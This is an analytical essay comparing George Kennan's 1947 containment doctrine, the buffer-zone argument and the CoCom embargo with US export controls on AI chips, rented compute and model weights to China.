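# Containment as a Template for AI Chip Export Controls: What the 1947 Doctrine Fits and What It Misses

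## Kennan's 1947 doctrine and today's AI chip controls

Containment was the US policy of patiently blocking Soviet expansion wherever it appeared until the Soviet system broke up or moderated. The American diplomat George Kennan gave the policy its name and reasoning in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct* (1947), and some version of it guided US foreign policy until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Since October 2022, the United States has been blocking China in a narrower way, by requiring anyone who wants to send the most powerful AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, to China to get the US government's permission first. The government keeps writing rules to close new routes to Chinese users. Since November 2026, those rules have also covered chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore and a few other intermediary countries.

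Today's AI chip controls look a lot like containment. How far the likeness goes depends on what kind of thing a chip is and on what Kennan argued, which differs slightly from the usual summaries.

### From the telegram to the article

In early 1946 Kennan was running the US embassy in Moscow as chargé d'affaires. On 9 February Stalin gave a speech that treated the wartime alliance as over and called for a rapid military and industrial build-up. The State Department asked Kennan to explain it. His reply of 22 February, about 5,000 words long, became known as the Long Telegram (Kennan 1946). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' essay *George Kennan and the Long Telegram*, Kennan was attacking the assumption that Washington could improve Soviet behaviour by offering economic and diplomatic incentives.

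Kennan traced Soviet hostility to causes inside Russia. He thought its rulers had always sensed that their rule was archaic and fragile beside Western systems, and had feared what would happen if their people learned how others lived. Marxism gave them a respectable doctrine to justify that fear and an excuse to continue the dictatorship. Nothing the United States offered would remove the fear. But Kennan's telegram was also hopeful, because he believed Soviet leaders had no fixed plan and took no needless risks. Argument did not move them, but they were "highly sensitive to logic of force" and usually pulled back when they met strong resistance.

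A test came in Iran within two weeks. Under wartime agreements all foreign troops had to leave the country by 2 March 1946, but Soviet troops stayed. The United States protested and sent the battleship *Missouri* to the eastern Mediterranean. On 25 March Kennan reported from Moscow that the Soviet Union had agreed to leave within six weeks. The historian C. Ben Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment*, counts this as the first test of containment and a success. The case is less clear than that, because Moscow withdrew partly in return for an oil agreement that it got from Iran that spring, which the Iranian parliament rejected the following year.

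The telegram did not settle US policy either. The Truman administration kept wavering between confrontation and cooperation through the rest of 1946, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004). That changed in February 1947, when Britain told Washington that it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey. On 12 March Truman asked Congress to aid both countries, on the principle that the United States should help free peoples resist subjugation, and Congress provided $400 million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Marshall Plan for rebuilding Western Europe followed, and Kennan, by then head of the State Department's new Policy Planning Staff, helped design it.

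Kennan drafted the article in January 1947 as a paper for James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy. Someone who heard him speak at the Council on Foreign Relations that month urged the editor of *Foreign Affairs* to commission a piece from him. The journal printed the paper in July under the signature "X" because Kennan still worked for the State Department. His identity became known almost at once, and readers took the article for official policy. It was badly suited to that role because, as *The Foreign Service Journal* stresses, it set out a broad approach with little detail on what the United States should do.

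### The argument

Kennan begins with how ideology and the circumstances of holding power had shaped the Soviet leaders. Their ideology taught that capitalism and socialism were natural enemies, and holding power made that lesson useful. Once the regime had announced the destruction of the last capitalists at home, it could no longer blame them for the police state, so it needed an enemy abroad. Kennan therefore saw a Soviet signature on a friendly document as a tactical move and expected the hostility behind it to last until the system itself changed.

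Kennan argued that Soviet leaders were in no hurry because their doctrine held that their enemy's collapse was inevitable, so they had no need to risk what they already held and could retreat before superior force without feeling that they had lost. He thought they would yield more readily than Napoleon or Hitler at any one point, but that a single defeat would discourage them less. The whole policy depended on their patience. If they had in fact been in a hurry, firm barriers could have led to war instead of averting it.

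Kennan saw Soviet policy as patient but always moving. He compared it to a stream that flows wherever it can, trying to fill "every nook and cranny available to it in the basin of world power". When blocked in one place, it presses in another. He concluded that occasional bursts of American indignation would achieve little against it and that only an equally steady policy would work.

Kennan therefore made the prescription for which the article became famous, that the United States should apply "counter-force at a series of constantly shifting geographical and political points", which shift with Soviet policy. The policy is reactive by design, because the Soviet Union chooses the place and the United States responds there. Kennan added the condition that the United States avoid threats and bluster, since public humiliation might leave Moscow unable to retreat even when it wanted to. American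 demands should let Moscow comply without losing too much prestige.

Kennan asked his readers to *suppose* that the West contained Soviet power for ten to fifteen years, and then considered what the Soviet Union would face in that time. Its population was exhausted. Its economy had plenty of heavy industry but no real highway network. Stalin would have to hand over power to somebody, and the previous succession, from Lenin, had taken twelve years to consolidate and cost millions of lives. In the last part of the article, Kennan wrote that the United States could add to these strains and so promote tendencies that must end in "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". He gave no date for this outcome, although a common summary has him predicting it after ten to fifteen years of containment. He thought it a strong possibility that the decay was already well advanced, but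 admitted that nobody could prove or disprove it, and the Soviet Union lasted another 44 years.

Kennan also took it as fact that Russia was by far the weaker party. He thought the outcome depended on how America conducted itself at home. If it visibly coped with its own problems, Soviet predictions of capitalist decay would look foolish, while division would encourage Moscow.

Historians still argue over what Kennan meant by counter-force. Wright found both soft and hard versions in his papers from 1944 to 1947. In a lecture at the National War College in September 1946, Kennan listed psychological, economic, political and diplomatic weapons, and thought they would suffice as long as the United States kept "a preponderance of strength". Four months later he also asked for a mobile task force to fight limited wars. He later insisted that he had meant the political containment of a political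 threat. But the columnist Walter Lippmann had already complained in autumn 1947 that the policy would tie the United States to military holding actions all around the Soviet perimeter.

Some Americans objected to containment itself as well as its method. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they still hoped for cooperation and feared that an adversarial stance would bring about the confrontation it assumed. Kennan's account of Soviet motives already contained a reply, which was that if the hostility came from inside the Soviet Union, American restraint could not end it. That claim was specific to the Soviet Union, so anyone who applies his doctrine to another rival has to show that the rival's hostility also comes from within.

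### Chips, weights and licences

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. A modern AI model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output by multiplying it through large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications can be done at the same time. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, can do roughly 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP is 990 × 16, or a little under 16,000. BIS set the main threshold at 4,800 in its October 2023 rules.

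Training a model, which means setting the numbers inside it (its parameters), takes far more arithmetic than one chip can supply. The number of operations needed is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, a large model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A single H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its peak would need about three thousand years. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, enough to finish in about ten weeks. Newer frontier models need even more computation, and so does running a finished model for millions of users.

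Total computing power, or compute, is therefore what matters, and a developer does not need to own the chips that supply it. A Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre through the cloud without importing any. US officials call this remote access.

Very few firms can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them and AMD is its main rival as a seller, while Google and Amazon design their own. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company fabricates most of these designs, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. This narrow supply chain gives Washington leverage. Because chips made in Taiwan depend on American software and tools, the United States claims legal authority over many that never enter the country. The newest rule narrows the ways in which fabricators and packaging companies can show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls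 outside the controls, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with the file can run the model. At two bytes each, the weights of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk, and Meta put them online for public download. Customs officers can count chips but can do little about a file. In January 2025, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on model weights, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

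AI chips are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military applications. The same H100 can help train a model that reads X-rays or one that picks out targets. In a 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security called AI a "quintessential dual-use technology" and cited better access to health care and education among its benefits. A blanket export ban would sacrifice those benefits and a great deal of American business, so the government uses licences to sort buyers.

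An export licence is government permission for one shipment or one class of shipments. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 includes China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Where the rules require a licence, BIS judges the application under a published review policy, which may favour approval, favour refusal or call for case-by-case review. This policy can matter more than the list of controlled goods. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how BIS weighs applications for AI chips without changing the list.

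BIS's mission statement pairs export control with a second job that is in tension with it, "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership", which depends on sales. The November 2026 press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* announced both new restrictions and a commitment to spreading American technology around the world.

"Super Intelligence" in that title means ordinary AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Existing laws keep their wording, according to the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). An "SI chip" in a BIS rule is therefore an AI chip, and the term does not refer to what researchers call superintelligence,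 meaning machines far cleverer than people.

### Where the two policies line up

Most parts of Kennan's scheme have some counterpart in the chip controls.

| | Containment, 1947 | AI chip controls, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | The Soviet Union: hostile for reasons of its own, patient, and weaker than the West | China: under a US arms embargo, and the main US competitor in AI |
| Thing that spreads | Soviet political power | Chips, rented compute, model weights |
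| Barrier | Counter-force wherever Soviet pressure appears | A licence requirement on each route to Chinese users |
| Buffer | Countries along the Soviet edge, such as Iran, Greece and Turkey | Countries that could pass chips on or rent them out, such as Malaysia and Singapore |
| Expected outcome | Break-up or gradual mellowing of Soviet power | A continued US lead, and no use of US technology against US security |

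The buffer is the most recent addition to the chip controls. Morrison Foerster report that since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have a US headquarters. A separate control covers chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. A buffer against Soviet troops had to lie between them and something worth defending. Because compute can be rented from anywhere with electricity and a network connection, this buffer can include countries as far from China as Brazil.

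Kennan wanted to stop the Soviet Union from extending its political control over other countries, whereas the chip controls deny China an input it wants to obtain. The people facing Soviet pressure mostly had reason to resist it, but the companies that handle chips bound for China make money by selling or renting them. The controls therefore have to restrain willing sellers as well as a determined rival.

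The contrast is not absolute, since Kennan also wanted to deny the Soviet Union resources. Wright shows that he urged an end to Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid programme, opposed postwar credits and favoured secrecy about the atomic bomb. But he told the War College in 1946 that economic pressure on Russia would bring no quick results, though it might add up over a long period. He thought it more promising against the smaller satellite states, which needed outside help to develop. Kennan treated denial as one of several tools, while the chip controls rely on it almost entirely.

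Denying a rival an input also changes how it can respond. A Soviet leadership that found Iran closed could wait or try somewhere else. A Chinese developer that cannot buy H100s has those options too, but it can also buy from Chinese chipmakers, which gain customers from the US controls that they might otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Kennan's argument doesn't account for that response, because Moscow could not manufacture a substitute for control of Iran or Greece.

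## The buffer-zone argument and why it is hard to test

A buffer zone is a belt of third countries that a power holds or supports between itself and a rival to stop an advance before it reaches anything vital. In his 1947 article, Kennan wrote only that the United States should meet Soviet pressure at "constantly shifting" points, and he named no line of countries to hold. The buffer is an older idea that entered American policy in the spring of 1947 through the argument over aid to Greece and Turkey.

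### From the cordon sanitaire to NSC 68

A *cordon sanitaire* was originally a guarded line around a district with an epidemic. After the First World War, French leaders borrowed the phrase for the chain of states, from Finland through Poland to Romania, that separated Bolshevik Russia from the rest of Europe. The chain had one early test, when the Polish army drove back the Red Army outside Warsaw in August 1920, but that test is hard to interpret because Polish troops had taken Kiev in May and the Soviet advance began as a counter-attack. The line then stayed mostly quiet until 1939, when Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to divide much of it between them.

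After 1945 Stalin built a belt on much of the same ground, this time facing west. According to Wright, Kennan conceded Moscow this protective belt from the Baltic to the Black Sea, though he wanted Washington to keep pressing for the independence of the countries inside it. He thought these countries served Moscow both as a shield against attack from the west and as a "springboard" for attacks on others, but a Soviet division in Poland looks much the same in either role.

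The American version began with Greece. In February 1947 Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, warned in *Crisis and Imminent Possibility of Collapse in Greece* (1947) that the country would probably lose its independence. He blamed an approaching financial collapse and efforts by the Greek communists and the Soviet-dominated governments of Albania, Yugoslavia and Bulgaria to prevent any recovery. Another State Department memorandum from the same crisis forecast that the rest of the Middle East would fall under Russian control too.

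Acheson then had to persuade sceptical congressional leaders. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold Warriors*, Secretary of State George Marshall spoke first, arguing that helping was right and that nobody else would do it, but he did not persuade them. Acheson compared Greece to a rotten apple in a barrel, saying its corruption would infect Iran and everything to the east, and would spread to Africa through Asia Minor and Egypt. Truman (1947) made a milder case in public, telling Congress in *Truman Doctrine* that if Greece fell, Turkey would feel the effect at once, disorder might spread through the Middle East, and European countries still struggling to rebuild would lose heart.

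Kennan made a similar argument at the National War College on 28 March. He said that Italy, France and the Iberian Peninsula might go communist, and England might turn isolationist, if the Soviet Union took a few key positions in the Near East. Yet three weeks earlier he had objected to the sweeping language in the draft of Truman's speech and opposed any aid to Turkey, which bordered the Soviet Union. A rival can see a buffer state on its border as a forward base.

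The chain argument took its broadest form in *NSC 68* (1950), a secret policy review that Truman ordered after the first Soviet atomic test. Dickinson College's *NSC-68 (1950)* records that a committee under the State Department official Paul Nitze drafted it. The drafters wrote that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere". They admitted that the West had lost little materially in the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, since Moscow could already draw on the country's resources, but they thought the damage to Western values was greater. On that reasoning, the buffer includes every country outside Soviet control, rather than only a belt of countries. The conclusions of *NSC 68* also include the aim of drawing Soviet power back from the "perimeter areas" around Russia's traditional borders and making the satellites independent, which would have undone the Soviet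 buffer that Kennan had accepted.

### The argument step by step

None of these officials set the reasoning out as a list. Put together from their documents, it goes like this:

1. The rival intends to expand, and will advance wherever it meets no resistance.
2. Each country that falls makes its neighbours easier to take.
3. The losses add up, and past some point no coalition could stop the rival.
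4. Nobody can tell in advance where that point lies.
5. Firm resistance in the countries in between will stop the advance there.
6. Holding those countries costs far less than the loss it prevents.

Therefore the defender should support the countries in between, and should do so early, whether or not each one matters much in itself.

The claims about a point of no return come from *NSC 68*, which warns of a gradual withdrawal "until we discover one day that we have sacrificed positions of vital interest". The claim about cost comes from Truman, who told Congress that the United States had spent $341 billion on winning the Second World War and that the aid came to little more than 0.1 per cent of that.

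His comparison amounts to an insurance calculation. Write *C* for the cost of the barrier, *p* for the chance that the rival intends to advance, *r* for the amount by which the barrier lowers the chance that an advance succeeds, and *L* for the loss if it does succeed. The barrier is worth its price when

*C* < *p* × *r* × *L*.

The aid cost $0.4 billion. If it might prevent another war as expensive as the last one, it pays for itself as long as *p* × *r* is more than about 1 in 850, where *p* is the chance of a Soviet advance and *r* is how much the aid reduces the advance's chance of success. A president who put the chance of an advance at only 1 per cent would still pay, provided the aid cut its chance of success by 12 percentage points. With a loss that large, the aid is worth paying for under almost any view of Soviet intentions, so nobody had to settle that question before acting. But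 the same calculation would justify aid to nearly any country, because it considers each commitment alone and ignores how the bills and risks add up.

The historical record counts most heavily against the claim that one country's fall to communism brings on the next. Acheson had listed Yugoslavia among the Soviet-dominated governments pressing on Greece. But the Yugoslav leader Tito broke with Stalin in 1948, and in 1949 he closed the border to the Greek communist guerrillas, which helped the government in Athens win its civil war. Kennan had told audiences in early 1947 that a communist party might follow a more independent line once it held power, and he mentioned the Chinese party as one that could. *NSC 68* noted Tito's break as a Soviet weakness but kept the claim anyway. Some evidence does support it, since Laos and Cambodia fell in the same year as South Vietnam, though Thailand did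 not.

### Hidden traffic and the missing counterfactual

Calling a buffer unverifiable may mean that nobody can see what gets through it. While Congress debated aid to Greece, a United Nations commission was still investigating alleged violations of the country's northern border. Kennan had warned in the Long Telegram that much Soviet pressure would come through labour unions, youth leagues, churches and other bodies for which Moscow took no responsibility. Soviet military strength was also hard to see. *NSC 68* cites a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954, but warns that the figures covered only the plants American intelligence knew of or could deduce.

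This is a problem of access, because an inspector free to travel anywhere in the Soviet Union could have counted the bombs. *NSC 68* treated arms control the same way. It called for agreements that Moscow could not break without detection, and concluded that effective control of atomic energy would require opening up the Soviet Union, which its rulers would not allow.

But the complaint may also be that nobody can know what would have happened without the barrier, and more inspectors do not help with that. If honest guards watched every crossing point for ten years and saw no intruders, their empty logbooks would be consistent with either a rival they had deterred or one that was never coming. Kennan wrote of his forecast of Soviet decay, "This cannot be proved. And it cannot be disproved." But his forecast was easier to test, because a state either survives or does not, while a border can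 stay quiet whether or not the guards deterred anyone.

Nuclear deterrence has the same difficulty. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* calls the absence of thermonuclear war the most important nonevent in human history and concedes that nobody really knows the reason for it, though many theorists are confident that they do.

### How much a quiet year is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, and it gives a rough measure of how little a defender learns from quiet. Suppose the defender starts out thinking it equally likely that the rival does and does not intend to advance. If the rival intends to and the barrier holds, let the chance of a year with no visible advance be 0.9, because the rival usually judges the attempt hopeless. If the rival has no such intention, let the chance of a quiet year be 0.98. It falls a little short of 1 because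 border incidents happen anyway. After one quiet year, the probability that the rival intends to advance is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.45 / 0.94 ≈ 0.48.

The defender's estimate has moved from 0.50 to 0.48. A better barrier makes a quiet year even less informative. If it raised the 0.9 to 0.98, a quiet year would carry no information about the rival's intentions.

An incident is much stronger evidence than a quiet year. On the same figures, the chance of a visible advance in a given year is 0.1 if the rival intends one and 0.02 if it does not, so a single incident raises the probability of intent from 0.50 to 0.83. It would then take about nineteen quiet years to bring it back down to 0.50. That calculation treats each year as independent evidence, which probably overstates what quiet years show when the same rulers face the same barrier year after year. A defender can therefore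 reason correctly and still give one incident more weight than fifteen quiet years.

The calculation so far assumes that the barrier works, which a sceptic would question. Suppose the defender also thinks the barrier has only a 50% chance of working, and that a hostile rival facing a useless barrier would stay quiet in only three years out of ten.

| Probability that... | At the start | After a quiet year | After an advance |
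|---|---|---|---|
| the rival intends to advance | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| the barrier works | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| both are true, so the barrier is holding the rival back | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

After a quiet year, the defender should be more confident that the barrier works and less confident that the rival is hostile. The policy is justified by the claim that a working barrier is holding back a hostile rival, and the probability of that claim barely changes. After an advance, the defender should be nearly certain that the rival is hostile but should have lost most of its confidence in the barrier. The inputs are invented, but the same pattern will appear whenever a deterred rival and a harmless one are both likely to stay quiet.

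### Why the barrier tends to grow

Governments tend to draw only the conclusions that favor keeping the barrier. After a breach, they conclude that the rival is hostile and close the gap they blame for it, but they seldom ask whether the barrier works. If a period passes without a breach, they credit the barrier and overlook the chance that the rival was harmless, so they keep it and look for new places to extend it.

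*NSC 68* shows the habit clearly. It cites Soviet boldness as a reason for a rapid military build-up. But it also notes that the Kremlin had so far been careful to avoid a technical breach of the peace, and it calls such calm a "pseudo-peace" that Moscow enjoyed wherever it was not ready for a contest. It even suggests that Moscow might agree to control atomic weapons as part of a plan to disarm the United States and then move against Western Europe with conventional forces. Kennan, too, had discounted Soviet friendliness as a tactic. If aggression, calm and agreement all count as signs of hostility, none of them provides much evidence of it.

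The drafters had reason to read Soviet conduct this way. Stalin had broken his promise of free elections in Poland, and a mistake about Soviet good faith could have been fatal. They also said that concrete evidence of a decisive change in Soviet policies would change their minds. Mikhail Gorbachev provided that evidence four decades later, when he let American inspectors into Soviet missile bases and then let the satellite states leave Soviet control. The belief in Soviet hostility could therefore be disproved, but only by a change big enough to end the conflict.

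A barrier can also change the behavior of the rival it is meant to guard against. Kennan observed that anyone who treats the world as his enemy for long enough is "bound eventually to be right". He was writing about the Soviet leaders, but the remark applies just as well to their opponents. Because a barrier can frighten or anger a rival that had no plans to advance, a later advance is weaker evidence of what the rival originally wanted.

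Places without a barrier provide better evidence. In January 1950 Acheson, by then secretary of state, described an American defence line in the Pacific that left out South Korea. Stalin had earlier refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South, but he approved one that spring, and North Korea attacked in June. Historians disagree about how much Acheson's speech influenced the decision. Even so, Korea is better evidence that Moscow would back an advance where it expected little resistance than the absence of attacks in Western Europe, however long it lasted.

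### Lippmann's objection

In *Excerpts from The Cold War*, the columnist Walter Lippmann (1947) agreed that the United States should set its power against Soviet power, but objected that Kennan's containment policy would let the Kremlin decide when, where and in what local circumstances each contest took place. According to Time's *Lippmann's Cold War*, he also thought the policy would need a blank cheque from Congress for money and troops, which the American constitutional system does not allow. His summary of the plan as "holding the line and hoping for the best" was not entirely fair to Kennan, who used those words in a sentence denying that American policy had to stop there.

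Lippmann also objected that the United States would have to recruit what he called "satellites, clients, dependents, and puppets" along the Soviet edge. According to American Foreign Relations' *Containment*, he expected these clients either to drag Washington into crises or to force it to abandon them and face charges of appeasement. Meanwhile, Washington would neglect its natural allies in Western Europe, who could see that a war starting on the perimeter would spread to their land.

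Weak clients also make hidden traffic worse. A government that receives aid because it is under threat has little reason to report that the threat has passed. Washington partly guarded against this in Greece. Acheson's warning rested on reports from three Americans in Athens, and Truman asked Congress for American staff to supervise how the Greeks spent the money. Lippmann warned that this kind of interference in a client's affairs would put off better allies.

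Lippmann wanted American diplomacy to concentrate on getting the Soviet, British and American armies out of continental Europe. Once the Red Army had gone home, any return would be "an open, unmistakable act of military aggression", and the United States could answer by striking at the vital centres of Russia. Lippmann acknowledged in *Cold War* (1947) that Soviet propaganda and infiltration would continue, but without overwhelming military power behind them.

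Lippmann's plan would have made Soviet intentions easier to read. With no barrier, and a 0.3 chance that a hostile rival stays quiet anyway, one quiet year would lower the probability of hostile intent from 0.50 to 0.23. Lippmann kept a deterrent in reserve, so the real figure would lie between that and 0.48. But the defender has to take the barrier down to get this information, and anyone who believes that losses become irreversible past an unknown point will refuse to try. A similar experiment took place in Austria, where all four occupying powers withdrew in 1955 and the Soviet army never came back. Austria was small and had declared itself neutral, so the result is weak evidence of what would have happened in Germany.

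Brands, in *The Lessons of Containment*, recalls that Lippmann called the policy a "strategic monstrosity" and said it could not work. He was wrong on the largest points. The Atlantic allies he expected the United States to lose joined it in NATO in 1949, and the Soviet Union eventually broke up. He was closer to right about client states. The United States fought for years to save South Vietnam, which collapsed two years after the last American combat troops left. The National Interest's *Kennan's Containment Strategy* points out that supporters and sceptics of that war could both have appealed to containment.

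### Kennan's corrections

Containment can support either side of the argument over Vietnam, so it lacks a rule for choosing which places to defend. Kennan later said that he had such a rule in mind, and that people had misunderstood both the means he intended and the places he wanted to defend.

In April 1948 Kennan drafted a letter to Lippmann about the means of containment, but never sent it. He wrote that the Russians "don't want to invade anyone" and preferred to work through local communists, so the right defence was healthy political life in the threatened countries. Later in the letter he wrote that containment had worked better than he would have dared to hope, and he counted the absence of communist takeovers in Iran, Turkey and Greece among its successes. This is consistent with his view that the Russians did not want to invade, since a takeover by local communists is not an invasion.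 But it is also hard to know whether a takeover would have happened without containment. It is especially unclear that American aid made the difference in Turkey, where there was no civil war.

Wright doubts that Kennan's line between political and military means was ever so clear. In December 1947 Kennan had suggested that Washington carefully consider sending combat troops to Greece. In February 1948 he also made a testable prediction, that the United States would be able to do business with the Russians within six months if Congress passed the Marshall Plan. Congress passed it in April, and in June Stalin blockaded Berlin.

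Kennan explained in his memoirs that the places he had in mind were five centres of industrial power: the United States, Britain, the Rhine valley, the Soviet Union and Japan. The Soviets controlled only one of the five, and the task was to keep them from taking the others. Wright found no direct evidence that Kennan was thinking this way in 1947, but there are hints. That March he told his students that France was the only other country he could think of that deserved a commitment like the one to Greece, and he ruled out China. By May he wanted to help all of Western Europe and was willing to consider Korea, so even he found it hard to keep the list short.

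In *Strategies of Containment* (1982), the historian John Lewis Gaddis named the two approaches strongpoint defence and perimeter defence, terms scholars still use. Strongpoint defence means holding the few places that decide the outcome and accepting losses elsewhere, while perimeter defence means resisting at every point on the line. Gaddis placed Kennan's thinking on the strongpoint side and *NSC 68* on the perimeter side. Lippmann had read the 1947 article as a plan for perimeter defence, and he had grounds to, since Kennan called for counter-force "at every point" where the Russians showed signs of encroaching.

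Strongpoint defence deals with much of Lippmann's complaint. The defender picks the ground, needs fewer clients, and can ignore a breach somewhere unimportant. But it depends on judging losses by their material importance. If the fall of Greece might frighten the French into giving up, Greece becomes part of the defence of the Rhine, and by the same reasoning any border village can become a strongpoint. Kennan reasoned this way in March 1947 when he worried about the psychological effects of Soviet gains in the Near East, and *NSC 68* took the reasoning further with Czechoslovakia. Even a strict list of strongpoints only reduces the number of places to defend, without supplying the missing counterfactual. If the Rhine stays quiet, it is as hard as it is with Greece to know whether defending it was the reason.

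### What carries over to chips

Shipments of AI chips are much easier to observe than political influence. Nvidia knows how many processors it sells, and an inspector can count them in a data centre. Checking sales records and inspecting data centres costs money, but it can reveal some of the hidden traffic through the countries that now stand between American suppliers and China. These checks work less well for rented computing, which crosses borders without any cargo, and even less well for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

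The missing counterfactual is also a problem for chip controls, in a slightly different form. Chinese companies' orders show that they want American chips, but an inspector cannot observe what Chinese developers or the Chinese army would have done with the chips they failed to get. Suppose that in five years American models are still ahead and nobody has found a Chinese weapon that depends on American chips. The controls may be the reason. Or Chinese laboratories may have fallen behind because they lacked money or experience, and the army may have had no use for the chips. An exact count of every processor in Malaysia would not show which explanation is right.

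## Export controls in the original containment policy, 1947 to 1994

Containment included export controls. In March 1948, eight months after Kennan's article appeared, the United States began to require licences for its exports to Europe, and from 1950 to 1994 it ran a joint embargo with its allies on advanced goods for the Soviet bloc. Kennan's article proposed no export controls, so this later record is the closer precedent for the chip rules. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025) studied it for that reason in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. They concluded that the list of controlled goods grows, that the goods leak through anyway, and that the embargo sets allies against one another. They give strong evidence that goods leak through, but weaker evidence that the list grows.

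### Licences for Europe

Some of the pressure for export controls came from Congress. In late 1947 Representative John Taber of New York complained that American firms had shipped $113 million worth of goods to the Soviet Union in nine months, including machine tools and generators. He said the United States was providing "the things with which Russia can destroy us". Time magazine thought he was overstating his case, because the shipments were a tiny part of American exports.

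Kennan doubted that economic pressure on Russia would work quickly, but on 26 November 1947 his Policy Planning Staff finished PPS/17, a paper on American exports to the Soviet Union and its satellites. The website *George F. Kennan on the Web* lists the paper and quotes a foreword in which Kennan accepted responsibility for everything the staff produced but said that most of it came out of constant discussion with colleagues. In December the government decided to use export controls against the Soviet bloc for national security reasons.

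From 1 March 1948, anyone sending goods from the United States to Europe needed a licence under what officials called the R procedure. The rule also covered shipments to Britain, France and the other countries about to receive Marshall Plan aid, so Washington could refuse goods to the Soviet bloc without openly singling it out. The State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Consul General at Peiping (Clubb)* (1949) describes the two lists used in the system. List 1A covered the goods of greatest strategic importance, many of them of direct military use, and Washington kept most of these out of Eastern Europe. List 1B covered capital goods with several possible uses, which exporters could send there only in limited quantities. Exporters got licences for most other goods automatically.

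American export licences did not control where goods went after their first destination. In a 1948 memorandum, the Department of Commerce admitted that it had made no provision to stop other countries from passing American goods on to Eastern Europe, and that it lacked the money and staff to try. Its officials thought the best remedy would be the navicert, a certificate that Britain had used in wartime to let approved cargoes through its blockade. If that was too drastic, they wanted the Marshall Plan agreements, which Washington had yet to conclude, to include a promise to stop such shipments. They also noted that Britain had agreed to let the Soviet Union buy materials that Washington did not want American firms to sell.

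The 1949 telegram also set out a plan to extend the R procedure to China, where Communist forces had taken Beijing that January. Washington wanted mainly to stop American goods from passing through China to the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and North Korea. It planned to control goods less strictly, at least at first, if they seemed likely to stay in the Chinese civilian economy. American export policy first treated China as a transit country, as it has treated Malaysia and Singapore since the licence rule of November 2026. China soon became a target in its own right. In 1951, with Chinese troops fighting Americans in Korea, the National Security Council proposed in a draft policy, NSC 104/2, to continue banning all exports to China.

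By then the licences had almost ended American trade with the Soviet bloc. Commercial exports to the Soviet Union and six Eastern European countries fell from $207.5 million in 1947 to $26.1 million in the first ten months of 1950, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1951*. But the bloc's trade with the rest of the world stayed fairly stable, and in 1950 the Soviet Union and its allies, including China, still bought about $1.7 billion of goods from the West. These totals don't show which goods got through, and the most sensitive machinery may well have become scarce. Still, the United States had cut off only a small part of what the bloc bought abroad, and it needed European help to do more.

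### How CoCom worked

American, British and French officials planned the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in secret talks that ended in November 1949. It opened in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Portugal, Greece, Turkey and Japan had joined by 1953. Spain and Australia brought the total to seventeen in the 1980s. Sweden and Switzerland, which both made goods on CoCom's control list, stayed out to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how CoCom worked.

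No treaty bound CoCom's members, and CoCom could not punish those who broke its rules. The members probably never put the agreement in writing. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* describes it as a gentlemen's understanding that required unanimity. The informality and secrecy helped keep some members in CoCom, because a public embargo might have clashed with their own laws or stirred opposition at home.

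In the early years, American aid held CoCom together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was $1.8 billion. Congress tried to use that leverage in the Battle Act of 1951, which provided for ending aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the bloc, but no president ever cut off aid under the act. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East had overtaken American aid, and the threat lost most of its force. The allies still stayed in CoCom for another four decades, so they must have seen some value in it.

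CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members rarely argued about the first two, since the purpose of those goods was clear. They argued mainly over the industrial list, which covered dual-use goods such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers. CoCom sorted this list into three grades. Members agreed not to sell List I goods to the bloc at all. They could sell List II goods up to a set quantity or value. They could sell List III goods freely, provided they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale to the committee.

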